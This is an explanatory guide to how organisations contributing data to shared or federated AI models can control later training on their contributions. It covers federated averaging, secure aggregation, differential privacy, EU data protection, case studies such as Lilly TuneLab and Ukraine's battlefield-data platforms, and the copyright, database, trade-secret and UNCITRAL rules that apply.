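# How contributors to a shared AI model can limit further training on their data

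## How a shared model takes in its members' data, and what can be done with it later

A shared AI model is one that several organisations train together, usually because none of them has enough data to train a good one alone. A hospital may see only a few cases of a rare cancer each year, and a bank sees only its own customers' side of a fraud. In some of these projects one member, the model owner, holds the rights in the shared model and decides how it is used. The contributors are the members that supply data, or updates computed from their data, and the owner is often a contributor too.

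Contributors tend to join for one purpose, such as finding tumours on scans. Once training ends, the owner can train the model further, adapt it, copy it or sell it. A secondary training use is any training, beyond what the contributor agreed to, that uses its contribution or a model shaped by that contribution. How much say a contributor keeps over such uses depends first on what it handed over and whether the owner can continue training without the contributor.

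### Training and weights

Most models of this kind are neural networks, which are made up of layers of small, connected computing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has billions of weights.

Training adjusts the weights step by step. A program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this across all the examples, often many times.

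When training stops, the weights go into a file, and the model answers from that file without looking anything up in the training records. The file has no rows that belong to one member or one patient, but traces of individual records can survive in it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions, wrote in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and that people can sometimes extract it.

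### Pooling the data or leaving it in place

In the simplest arrangement, every member sends copies of its records to a common pool, and the owner or a contractor trains the model there. Once a member has sent its copies, it relies on others to control what happens to them.

In federated learning, each member keeps its records and trains a copy of the model on its own machines. It sends back only an update, meaning the new weights or the change in them. The orchestrator, the party that runs the central server, combines the updates into one model. Google researchers devised the method for mobile phones, where millions of devices may take part. Projects between organisations usually have fewer than a hundred members and sometimes only a handful, according to *Federated learning*, an introduction by Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity (2023) for the Open Data Institute. *OpenFL* (2021) describes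 software for such projects. The software began in a healthcare collaboration between Intel Labs and the University of Pennsylvania. When members use it, updates reach the model owner through the server, and all parties agree on the training plan before work starts.

Shteyn and colleagues point out that federated learning in its basic form uses no encryption, so it may reveal some information even though the records stay with the members. They concluded that privacy is not the method's most compelling benefit unless members add other protections.

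### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe for combining updates comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They called it federated averaging. When all members take part, one round goes like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the current weights to every member.
2. Each member trains the model on its own records, for one or more passes.
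3. Each member sends the resulting weights back.
4. The orchestrator averages them, counting each member in proportion to its number of records.

The next round starts from the average. Rounds continue for a fixed number of times or until the model performs well enough. As a formula, step 4 is

new weights = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ stands for the weights that member k sent back, nₖ for its number of records, n for the number of records of all members together, and Σₖ for the sum over all members.

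Take a project with five members, A to E, in which A owns the model.

| Member | Records (nₖ) | Share in the average (nₖ / n) |
|---|---|---|
| A (model owner) | 400,000 | 0.40 |
| B | 300,000 | 0.30 |
| C | 150,000 | 0.15 |
| D | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| E | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

In one round, local training might set one of the model's weights to 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.80 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.40 for E. The orchestrator computes the weighted average as 0.08 + 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.32. C's update counts for 0.15 of the average, and its high value raises the result noticeably.

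If C leaves after training and deletes all 150,000 records, the weight stays at 0.32, because the orchestrator computed it from a number C had already sent and the file contains no link to C's records. The same is true in a pooled project if A deletes its copies of C's files.

Redoing this one round without C would give 0.20 / 0.85, or about 0.235, but that would not remove C from the model either. A, B, D and E all started the following round from 0.32, so everything they sent afterwards already depended on C. This common starting point is part of what makes averaging work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them. The averaged model did better on the full training set than either model alone when both had started from the same weights, but it did badly when they had started from different ones. A contributor's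 influence is therefore mixed into every weight, and removing it afterwards takes a separate operation called unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used.

C's 0.15 share in the average is a poor measure of what C contributed. If C is the only member that treats a certain disease, nearly all of the model's ability with that disease may come from C. Orchestrators can also use criteria other than the record count. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a briefing by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, mentions systems that use voting to decide which members' models to include, and servers that give some members more weight based on statistics about their data.

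### Secondary training uses and what each of them needs

After the last round, A holds the finished weights. It can use them for some purposes without C, but needs C for others.

| Secondary training use | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on kept data | Someone trains the model, or a new one, on the contributors' records again | The raw records, or the contributors' cooperation |
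| Further training for a new purpose | Training continues from the shared weights on new data and yields a derived model | The weights and the new data |
| Distillation | A new model learns from the shared model's answers and becomes a distilled model | Access to the model |
| Generating synthetic data | The shared model produces artificial records, which then train other models | Access to the model, if it is a generative one |
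| Handing the weights to others | A partner, buyer or subsidiary receives the file and trains from it | The weights |

The choice between a pool and federated learning matters most for retraining. If A holds C's records in a pool, A can use them to train a model of a different design, or for a different task, for as long as the copies exist. In federated learning, A would need C's machines to run the training again, and C can decline. Stored updates are a weak substitute for the records, because a member computes each update to improve the model as it stood in that round. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep updates once the server has applied them, but an orchestrator using their method can still do so.

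A can train the model further without the other members. It has 400,000 records of its own and can start from weights already trained on a million. A bank could turn a fraud detector into a tool for scoring loan applicants this way. Further training also does not reliably remove what the model learned from earlier data. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the final model still extract personal data from the public text. The CNIL treats this kind of retention as something to test for.

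Distillation requires even less. Someone feeds the shared model many inputs, records its answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. A customer who pays per query can do this as well as the owner can. The owner can make it harder by limiting the number of queries or by returning only the final answer instead of a full list of probabilities. C can impose these limits only if it controls access to the model.

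How useful a model is for making synthetic data depends on its type. A model that generates text or images can produce any number of artificial records. A classifier that outputs "tumour" or "no tumour" is of little use for this, so A would have to build a separate generator and would want the raw records to do it.

Each recipient of the weights can train the model further, distil it, and pass the file on again without ever having dealt with C. Data protection authorities think plans to share a model should be settled early. The EDPB says the description of a model's purpose during development could include whether the responsible party intends to sell or distribute it to third parties.

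### What secure aggregation and differential privacy protect

Contributors worried about their data will often hear of two protective techniques, secure aggregation and differential privacy. Both address a real leak, which *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. In common designs, some of the model's weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who inspects that user's update can tell which words the user typed.

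The orchestrator has no need to see single updates, though. It needs their sum. Secure aggregation lets it compute the sum without seeing the parts. In the example above, let each member multiply its value by its number of records in thousands: A gets 80, B 90, C 120, D 10 and E 20. The total is 320, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.32 again. To hide its 120, C agrees with D in secret on a random number, say 500. C adds it and sends 620; D subtracts it and sends −490. Every other pair of members does the same with a number of its own. No single message now means anything, and in the total all the random numbers cancel. (The real protocol works with remainders after division by a large number, which makes each masked value look completely random.)

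Bonawitz and colleagues added two safeguards for members that drop out halfway. Members hold pieces of one another's secrets, so the remaining members can remove a missing member's masks from the total. A second mask keeps a member's update hidden if it arrives late rather than not at all. More than half the members must finish the round, and the threshold rises to two thirds if the server might lie about who dropped out.

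The protection weakens as the group gets smaller. Bonawitz and colleagues had in mind about 10,000 phones per round. In a project with five members, A can subtract its own 80 from the total of 320 and learn that the other four sent 240 between them. If B, D and E told A their figures, A could work out C's.

Secure aggregation doesn't limit what someone might later infer from the total or the finished model, but differential privacy does. The training program caps how much any one person's data can move the weights and adds random noise. If two datasets differ only in one person's data, the probability of any given training outcome differs between them by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. (A common looser version allows a tiny extra margin.) With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an observer of the weights learns very little about whether that person's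 data was included. *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on more efficient secure aggregation, describes secure aggregation combined with noise added across members as a provable guarantee that nobody can reconstruct individual users' data from the messages.

The guarantee can cover one person's records or all of a member's records. Hiding one patient among a million has little effect on the model's performance, but hiding all 150,000 of C's records would require the weights to be nearly the same with or without them, so C's participation would add almost nothing to the model.

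Neither technique restricts what anyone does with the finished weights. With secure aggregation, the weight in the example is still 0.32, apart from rounding, and A has the same file as before. With differential privacy, the weights are noisier, but A can still train them further, distil the model or sell it. The mathematical guarantee also covers anything A computes from the weights alone. This protects the patients in any later model made this way, but it gives C no means of objecting to such a model.

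### Whether updates and models count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. If updates or weights are personal data, whoever holds them has legal duties, including limits on using them for new purposes.

Authorities advise against assuming that updates are anonymous. The European Union briefing, which does not set out an official policy position, calls for case-by-case analysis. It considers reconstructing training data from updates complicated and expects it to work for only a fraction of the data, but warns that a model that one member has just trained discloses more about that member's data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office gives a similar warning in *Federated learning* and recommends combining federated learning with other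 protections. That document is under review after a change in UK law.

According to the EDPB, a finished model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, both the likelihood that someone extracts a person's data directly from the weights and the likelihood that queries reveal it must be insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment must cover all means that the model's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and a model open to the public may need tougher tests than one that only employees can access. The CNIL expects providers to document this analysis and, in most cases, to test their own model by attacking it.

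Under the newest guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (draft, July 2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In the example, weights that are anonymous in A's hands would become personal data for A as well if A is reasonably likely to pass them to a company that can identify patients from them. A contract clause forbidding the company to try would not be enough on its own to prevent this, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a complement to technical measures.

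Even where a model contains personal data, the law covers only part of what a contributor wants to protect. The EDPB distinguishes details about people in the dataset from general knowledge drawn from it. In its example, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new applicant. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but it does not make the old loan records personal. Such patterns are usually what an owner wants to carry into its next model. A drug company that contributed measurements of molecules gets no protection from these rules, because its data is not about people.

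## Finding out who holds the data, the updates and the model

Before joining a project, a contributor needs to know who will hold the raw data, who will receive the updates, who will keep the weights and who will have the right to decide on new training. These can be four different organisations. In the five-member example, A owns the model, but A might hire a contractor to run the server and rent storage for the weights from a cloud company. Both would then hold updates or weights derived from C's data, and C might have no contract with either.

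Having a copy is separate from having the right to use it. B might keep the finished weights on its own machines with no right to train them further, while A has every right in the model but depends on the contractor for the file. For each item, C should ask who has a copy, who can read it and what happens to it when C leaves. C also needs to know whether the holder of the right to train the model further decides alone, and whether it could sell that right to another company.

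### Market, infrastructure and ownership

According to *The governance of federated learning* (Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci, 2025), the kind of organisation that ends up running a federated project depends on decisions on three layers: the data market, the infrastructure and the ownership of the model. Participants consider them in that order.

Data markets range from competitive to collaborative. In a competitive market, organisations guard their data because rivals could profit from it. Hospitals and research centres often collaborate, building datasets together to improve care. Banks and insurers normally compete but may cooperate on a shared problem.

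The infrastructure can be centralised, with one orchestrator combining all the updates, or decentralised, with members exchanging updates directly under an agreed protocol. Decentralised training sends C's updates to other members instead of a central server, so C has more recipients to check. A middle option is for a trusted outsider with no economic interest in the model to run the server. Barbereau and colleagues give the example of a financial regulator overseeing the training of a fraud detector for a group of banks.

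Ownership here means who holds the intellectual property (IP) rights in the trained model and how the parties divide the benefits. One party can own everything, or several can share ownership, equally or unequally. In the EU, the parties can sign a research and development agreement before work begins. It covers ownership and access rights, registration of the rights, licensing, and what happens to the IP if the agreement ends.

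Leaving the question of ownership until last is risky for a contributor. By then the parties may have chosen a server and someone to run it, and C may have spent months preparing its data. C can raise the question at the first meeting.

Different combinations of these decisions lead to different organisational forms. Barbereau and colleagues found two in use and expect others to appear.

| Form | How it works | Status |
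|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Independent organisations work on one project and share the rights | In use, mostly in healthcare |
| In-house | One organisation runs the server and owns the model | In use for Google's phone keyboard |
| Joint venture | Members found a new organisation, share its ownership and usually sell the results | Expected |
| Third-party orchestrator | An outside body, such as a central bank, runs the server | Expected |
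| Decentralised autonomous organisation | Members govern the project through rules written in software | Speculative |

If one member owns a model trained on everyone's data, the project falls between the first two rows. Its ownership resembles the in-house form, but its data comes from independent organisations, as in a consortium. C is a little like a person whose phone helps train Google's keyboard, except that C can negotiate.

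### The power of the server operator and the initiator

Barbereau and colleagues argue that the orchestrator, whoever controls the central server, has considerable power. It decides how to combine updates, sets the schedule, and handles security and privacy. These choices can affect how accurate the model is and whose data shapes it most. The orchestrator may also have a say in selling the model and in who owns it.

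If A runs the server, it receives the updates and has the weights as soon as training ends. An independent operator could give A the finished weights but withhold the individual updates. The operator of a pool is in an even stronger position because it has the records themselves.

According to Barbereau and colleagues, the organisation that starts a collaboration typically controls it, because it largely decides how the members govern the project and relate to one another. A commercial initiator may use this control to make leaving difficult. Barbereau and colleagues expect other members that bring the most data, a crucial part of the data or a dominant market share to use that advantage in negotiations. C could do this with only 15% of the records if no other member has data on its patients' disease.

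This advantage can shrink as more members join, because the model's accuracy approaches a ceiling and each newcomer adds less. Barbereau and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised curve, not measurements, and raise it mainly because early members may later claim a larger reward. This pattern also suggests that C should ask for its terms before it sends its first update, while the model still lacks data like C's.

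The evidence behind the framework is thin. Two of the three authors discussed the subject in a workshop at a power systems conference in Budapest in September 2024, and the team then interviewed specialists, speaking to 15 experts in all from health, finance and energy. They tried the framework on a small set of mature projects, most of them in healthcare, and based its in-house form on the Google keyboard alone. All three authors work on federated learning projects and acknowledge that their own interpretations may have influenced the result. Their work is more useful as a list of questions than as proof of how often initiators dominate.

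### Lilly TuneLab

The American drug maker Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025 to give selected biotech companies access to models trained on years of Lilly's research data. Lilly says the data cost more than $1 billion to produce. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform* reports that Lilly expects the companies to contribute "training data" in return. The companies pay nothing for access, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*, and Lilly's models improve as more companies take part.

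*Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) describes an arrangement in which partners run Lilly's models on their own machines, train them further on their own data and send back only the updates. It is therefore misleading to call what leaves a partner's premises "training data". About a dozen startups had joined at launch, including Circle Pharma, insitro, Firefly Bio and Superluminal Medicines. They could choose from 16 models, some of which predict how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug and whether it is toxic.

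A third party hosts TuneLab. Buntz identifies the platform as Rhino Federated Computing's, which uses NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE. Neither Buntz nor Fierce Biotech reports whether Lilly can see each partner's updates or only the combined result. A startup working on an unusual class of molecule should find out, because someone who sees its updates might be able to infer what it is working on. Secure aggregation could hide each partner's updates, though less reliably with only a dozen members.

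Ownership of the improvements is the largest gap. Lilly provides the original models, and partners' updates improve them. Fierce Biotech and Buntz do not report who owns the improved versions, whether Lilly may use them in its own drug programmes or sell them, or whether a departing partner may keep a copy. Lilly's stated aim of improvement "for the benefit of others in the ecosystem and ultimately patients" is compatible with nearly any later training. Lilly has a fair case for some freedom here, since it paid for the original data and would struggle to maintain 16 models if every startup could veto every retraining.

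Some partners have a more complicated relationship with Lilly. Insitro said it would build new models for use within TuneLab, so it needs to settle who owns both those models and the improvements to Lilly's. A month before the launch, Superluminal signed a drug discovery deal with Lilly worth up to $1.3 billion. Buntz reports that the deal is separate from Superluminal's access to TuneLab, but a company in that position should check that neither contract extends to data covered by the other.

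New intermediaries can also join later. In January 2026 the laboratory technology company Revvity agreed to offer TuneLab's models through its software platform, Signals, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Revvity and Lilly partner to accelerate AI drug discovery models* (2026). A biotech that takes part through Signals also has to ask what Revvity receives.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

In Ukraine, the contributor runs the environment where developers train models. The defence technology cluster Brave1 took the first step in January 2026, when it opened the Brave1 Dataroom. CEPA, an American think tank, describes the Dataroom as a secure environment where developers train and test models on selected visual and thermal images, mainly to detect and intercept aerial threats.

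The Ministry of Defence's innovation centre, which created Ukraine's battle management system DELTA, also built a separate platform called Avengers Labs. The platform is built around 5 million labelled battlefield frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, most of them from DELTA. In March 2026 the government opened training on this kind of data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. They can train models without direct access to sensitive databases, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*.

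CEPA reports that each partner company receives only the data suited to its needs, while the full database stays under government control. A company building a system to intercept Shahed attack drones, for example, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of tanks. Sharing only part of the data also limits secondary training uses, because a model trained without the tank pictures can't pass on what they show.

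*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect personnel who are still fighting. According to a deputy defence minister cited in *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (Defense News, 2026), large consulting firms audit the platform's security every year.

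The legal basis is Resolution No. 310, which Ukraine's cabinet adopted on 12 March 2026. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary, sets out its main conditions:

- **Companies.** They must meet eligibility criteria and show that they are free of sanctions and of links with Russia. The ministry reviews each proposal within 30 days.
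- **Foreign defence authorities.** They can gain access through a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, states with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, states under certain EU restrictions on military transfers, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones.
- **Access agreements with companies.** The parties must define where and for how long the company may use the software, whether it pays, how the ministry monitors compliance, who is liable for breaches, how they resolve disputes and whether subcontractors may take part. The permission is non-exclusive.
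- **Data.** The resolution rules out direct access that would let anyone extract, copy or transfer the ministry's content.
- **Exports.** The ministry may export military goods developed in the project, a category that includes AI models, with a permit from the state export control service.

Asters does not say who owns a model that a company trains on the platform. It also summarises a government policy of April 2026 on IP in the defence industry, which stresses that the parties should settle in their documents who owns the results of development and who may use them. Ownership may therefore differ between agreements. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the first Ukrainian companies have signed licences, but does not give the terms.

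The weights are especially important because the perimeter keeps in only the images. A model that guides a drone generally has to run on the drone, so its weights must eventually leave the platform. The company could then train the model further or distil it without using any more Ukrainian images. Export control may give Ukraine a second chance to intervene when a foreign company wants to take its model out of the country. How well that would work depends on whether the company needs a permit to export a model it owns, which is not clear from Asters' summary.

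Few contributors could copy this arrangement in full. It requires computing power, security staff and data valuable enough that others will train their models on the contributor's premises. The partner also has to run its own algorithms on a system that someone else controls. Ukraine also has the advantage of not depending on its partners' models. The ministry says that its own target detection system, trained on the same dataset, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time.

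### Agreements between allied states

Several governments have made their own arrangements with Ukraine. DroneXL (2026) reports that Germany agreed a data partnership based on DELTA in April 2026, four months before Britain became the first foreign partner inside Avengers Labs. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that includes access to Avengers Labs, according to *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026).

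The British deal goes beyond letting companies train their own models. The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* with Ukraine lists "co-developed models" among the subjects of cooperation, along with secure routes for data and computing. A model developed by two states raises all four questions. A declaration of intent usually records a political commitment and leaves the enforceable terms to later agreements.

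The purpose of such a deal can be very broad. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, announced that the partnership would focus first on defence and national security. One of its first pilot projects combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The British government plans to use them to protect military bases from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence, and suggests that airports, prisons and railways could follow. Ukraine signed the partnership, so this is not necessarily a secondary training use. But a state that agrees to "defence" as a purpose, thinking of protection against invasion, may find that its data is used to detect protesters in another country.

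In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI, including accountability and traceability. These principles do not determine who owns a model trained on several members' data or who may retrain it, so a ministry that contributes to an allied model still has to settle both points in the project's agreement.

### A consortium with shared ownership

Shared ownership gives contributors a firmer legal position than TuneLab or Avengers Labs appears to offer. Barbereau and colleagues' main example is Federated Tumor Segmentation, which trained a tumour detection model with data from 71 sites on six continents while the sites kept their scans. Barbereau and colleagues classify the project as a consortium, a form they associate with shared IP. They also cite it when describing a university or non-profit acting as a trusted coordinator.

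However, a co-owner does not necessarily have a veto. If every owner must agree to new training, one hospital can block an improvement that the other 70 want for their patients. If a majority decides, the others may use a hospital's contribution despite its objection. The members need to agree on a voting rule and decide whether a hospital that leaves keeps its vote.

Barbereau and colleagues note that consortia usually do not commercialise their models and that sharing the IP may limit attempts to do so. This protects a hospital that does not want its scans used in a commercial product, but may be a drawback for members that hoped to recover their costs through sales.

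### The projects compared

The table lists answers to the four questions for these projects and for Google's keyboard, a baseline in which one company controls everything except the raw data. "Unknown" means the answer is not in the announcements and articles discussed above, though a prospective member may still be able to get it before signing.

| Project | Who holds the raw data? | Who receives the updates? | Who holds the weights? | Who decides on new training? |
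|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's keyboard | Users, on their phones | Google | Google | Google |
| Lilly TuneLab | Lilly and each partner keep their own | A platform hosted by a third party; Lilly's access to single updates is unknown | Lilly supplies the models and partners run them locally; ownership of improvements is unknown | Unknown |
| Brave1 Dataroom | The Ukrainian side, in a secure environment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
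| Avengers Labs, companies' own models | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | Training takes place on the ministry's platform; access to intermediate results is unknown | Unknown; export rules may apply | Unknown |
| Models co-developed by the UK and Ukraine | Ukraine holds the battlefield data; arrangements for British data are unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Federated Tumor Segmentation | Each of the 71 sites | The coordinator | Members share the IP; who keeps copies is unknown | The consortium; its voting rule is unknown |

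## Checking what rights a contributor has when the contract is silent

If an agreement does not mention later training, a contributor who objects to it has to rely on the general law. That law may give the contributor rights in the data itself, supply default rules that fill gaps in contracts, or restrict by statute what a recipient can do, for example through data protection law if the records are about people.

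### Why nobody owns data as such

In most legal systems, nobody owns data the way a person owns a machine. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for states to adopt, assumes in the explanatory note to its *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026) that data is not generally subject to property rights, so contracts remain an important source of rules about its use.

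Property law developed around things that only one party can hold at a time. If A takes C's scanner, C no longer has it, but if A copies C's scans, both have them. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database and wanted to keep the database until the publisher paid its bill. The court ruled against the company because the right to hold goods as security for a debt depends on possession, and nobody can possess something intangible.

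C therefore can't reclaim its data from A as it could reclaim a borrowed machine. It has to show that a more specific right covers the data and that the later training infringes that right.

### Copyright

To claim copyright, C must show that the material is an original work and that C holds the rights to it. In the EU, a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation. Laboratory values and bank transactions don't qualify, because they are facts. A radiologist's written report may qualify if the wording reflects free choices. A dataset may also qualify if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original, but copyright then protects only that selection or arrangement.

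Training normally involves copying works, which infringes copyright unless the owner permits it or an exception applies. EU law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. Under the first, anyone with lawful access may copy works for mining unless the rightholder has reserved that right. Under the second, research organisations may copy works to mine them for scientific research, even if a contract forbids it. A contributor that doesn't reserve its rights may therefore be unable to object to commercial mining, and one that shares reports with a university may be unable to prevent mining for research. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether training is fair use.

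Even if A copied the data lawfully during training, the finished weights might also contain copies of it. Two courts ruled differently on this question a week apart in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and argued instead that Stability had imported an infringing article. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not a copy of them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

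In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Regional Court of Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT returned largely word for word when given simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from all the data, not particular texts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even if only as probabilities, because prompts could reproduce them. In its view, the text and data mining exception covers copies made for analysis but not copies that remain in the model. The ruling was open to appeal.

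The courts differed partly because the Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics, whereas the London judge had evidence that the weights stored no images. A tumour classifier that outputs one word is closer to the London case, while a language model that repeats passages from C's reports is closer to the Munich one. To rely on the Munich case, C would need to get the model to output such passages. That is likely to be harder with a report that appears once in the training data than with popular lyrics, because models tend to memorise repeated texts more readily.

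### The EU database right

The EU also protects databases that contain no original work. The maker must show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. It can then, for 15 years, forbid others to extract or reuse all or a substantial part of the database. This right normally covers only makers based in the EU or the wider European Economic Area.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2004 that money spent on creating data doesn't count towards the investment needed for the EU database right. This could exclude much of what a drug company spends on experiments, although lawyers disagree about whether measuring a natural property creates data or obtains it. A hospital that makes scans to treat patients has a better claim based on the cost of checking and labelling them later.

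If A copies C's whole database into a new training system without permission, that is probably an extraction, but the two mining exceptions also apply. Further training from the existing weights is harder to challenge because A isn't copying the database again, so C would have to show that the weights hold a substantial part of it.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law often suits a company's data better because it protects facts. Under the EU's 2016 directive, C must show that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that C took reasonable steps to keep it secret. United States federal law has similar conditions. A hospital may struggle to show commercial value, but a drug company with unpublished measurements should be able to. C could undermine its claim by sending files to four other members who have no duty to keep them confidential.

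Training on the data is a violation only if A obtained the data unlawfully, or used or disclosed it in breach of a duty. The duty doesn't have to be in a written clause. In English law, for example, a recipient who knows that it received confidential information for a limited purpose can be bound to that purpose. Minutes, emails and the project proposal can therefore matter even if the contract is silent.

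The directive also covers "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. If a file of weights counts as "goods", which is unsettled, C would need to show that the model owed much of its performance to the misuse, but wouldn't need to find a copy of its data in the weights. The directive allows people to study a product they lawfully hold or that is publicly available, so a customer who distils the model may have a defence unless the customer's contract forbids this.

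### UNCITRAL's default rules on use

Courts can fill gaps in a contract with default rules, but few legal systems have rules written specifically for data. According to E+H's *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*, a law firm commentary, data contracts fall somewhere between licence, sale, access and service, depending on how the parties structure them. UNCITRAL has been working on default rules for data contracts since 2022. These would cover data pools, but they would apply only in states that enact them, and parties could agree otherwise.

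UNCITRAL's February 2026 text favours the recipient. Unless the parties agree otherwise, article 9 has these effects:

- The recipient may use the data for any lawful purpose, by any lawful means and without a time limit.
- The recipient may not provide the data to a third party.
- The provider may continue to use the data and may give it to others.

"Using" data means performing any operation on it, including training a model on it. If C sent scans to a pool for tumour detection and the agreement did not say what the scans could be used for, A could use them to train an insurance model, subject to data protection and other mandatory law. The delegates had not settled a bracketed paragraph that would require A to respect C's rights in the data. That paragraph would help C only if another law gave C such rights.

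C's best answer would be that the parties did agree on a purpose. Under the explanatory note, an agreement can exist outside the contract between provider and recipient, for instance in data exchange rules that both have accepted. A consortium's rulebook or a signed study protocol might also count.

C could also be liable if the contract is silent. Under article 8, the provider must supply data in compliance with the law and free of third-party claims it knew about that would impede the recipient's use. UNCITRAL's note connects this duty to the uses that article 9 allows. If C knows that its patients agreed only to cancer research but lets A take the data for "any lawful purpose", A might argue that C supplied defective data.

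### The test for derived data

Article 10 would let the recipient pass on derived data, meaning data that it generated by processing what it received and that is sufficiently distinct from the original. Delegates discussed the definition in New York in March 2026. *70th session of UNCITRAL Working Group IV*, an account by ICLRC, a Russian research centre whose experts took part, reports that the delegates agreed on a stricter version.

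| Question | February 2026 text | After the March 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| In what respects must the new data be distinct? | Content, format and structure | Content |
| What if someone can recover essentially identical data from it? | A circumstance to weigh | It is not derived data |
| What if it can substitute for the original? | A circumstance to weigh | It is not derived data |
| Does the recipient's investment count? | Yes, as a circumstance to weigh | Yes, in judging whether the content is distinct |

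A could have argued that a large investment outweighed some risk of recovery under the February text, but not under the March version. The exact wording still needs checking against the official documents, because ICLRC's account of another article conflicts with UNCITRAL's. ICLRC reports that most experts wanted to delete article 13, which covers "passive" provision, where the recipient supplies the means of access, but UNCITRAL's *The "passive" provision of data* (2026) records broad agreement to keep it.

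### Whether a trained model would pass

No court has applied this test to a model, and the draft has no rule specifically for weights, so the analysis below is based on the wording.

A file of weights probably counts as data, because the draft defines data as a representation of information in a form suitable for processing. Training processes the contributions, and the resulting weights have little in common with a set of scans. For most models, the outcome would therefore depend on whether the contributions can be recovered from the weights and whether the weights can substitute for them.

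The draft does not specify how much of the original data someone must be able to recover. If an attacker can extract 40 of the 150,000 records C provided, A would argue that the model does not yield "essentially identical" data, because 149,960 are missing. C would answer that each record is data it provided. A's reading fits the idea of comparing datasets, but it would allow A to hand over a model that leaks the most sensitive records. C's reading would exclude many language models because of a few memorised passages. A middle position would be to ask whether the recoverable part has value of its own.

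The answer could also change over time. A model might seem safe when A passes it to a partner, but someone might publish a better extraction method a year later. The February text does not specify the date for the assessment or who has to prove that recovery is possible.

C's better argument may be that the model substitutes for its data. Suppose C is a drug company that contributed toxicity measurements for thousands of molecules. A model that predicts those values accurately gives buyers much of what they would have paid C for, even though nobody can extract the original table. A would reply that predictions contain errors and that a regulator or a careful chemist would still want the measurements. C's argument would be weaker if it had contributed scans to a tumour classifier, because a laboratory that needs scans to train a different kind of model can't use the classifier instead. A generative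 model that produces realistic artificial scans might well be a substitute.

Investment generally favours A, which may have paid for the computing and the engineers. But the draft counts the recipient's investment, and in a joint project C did some of the work that made the model good, such as labelling.

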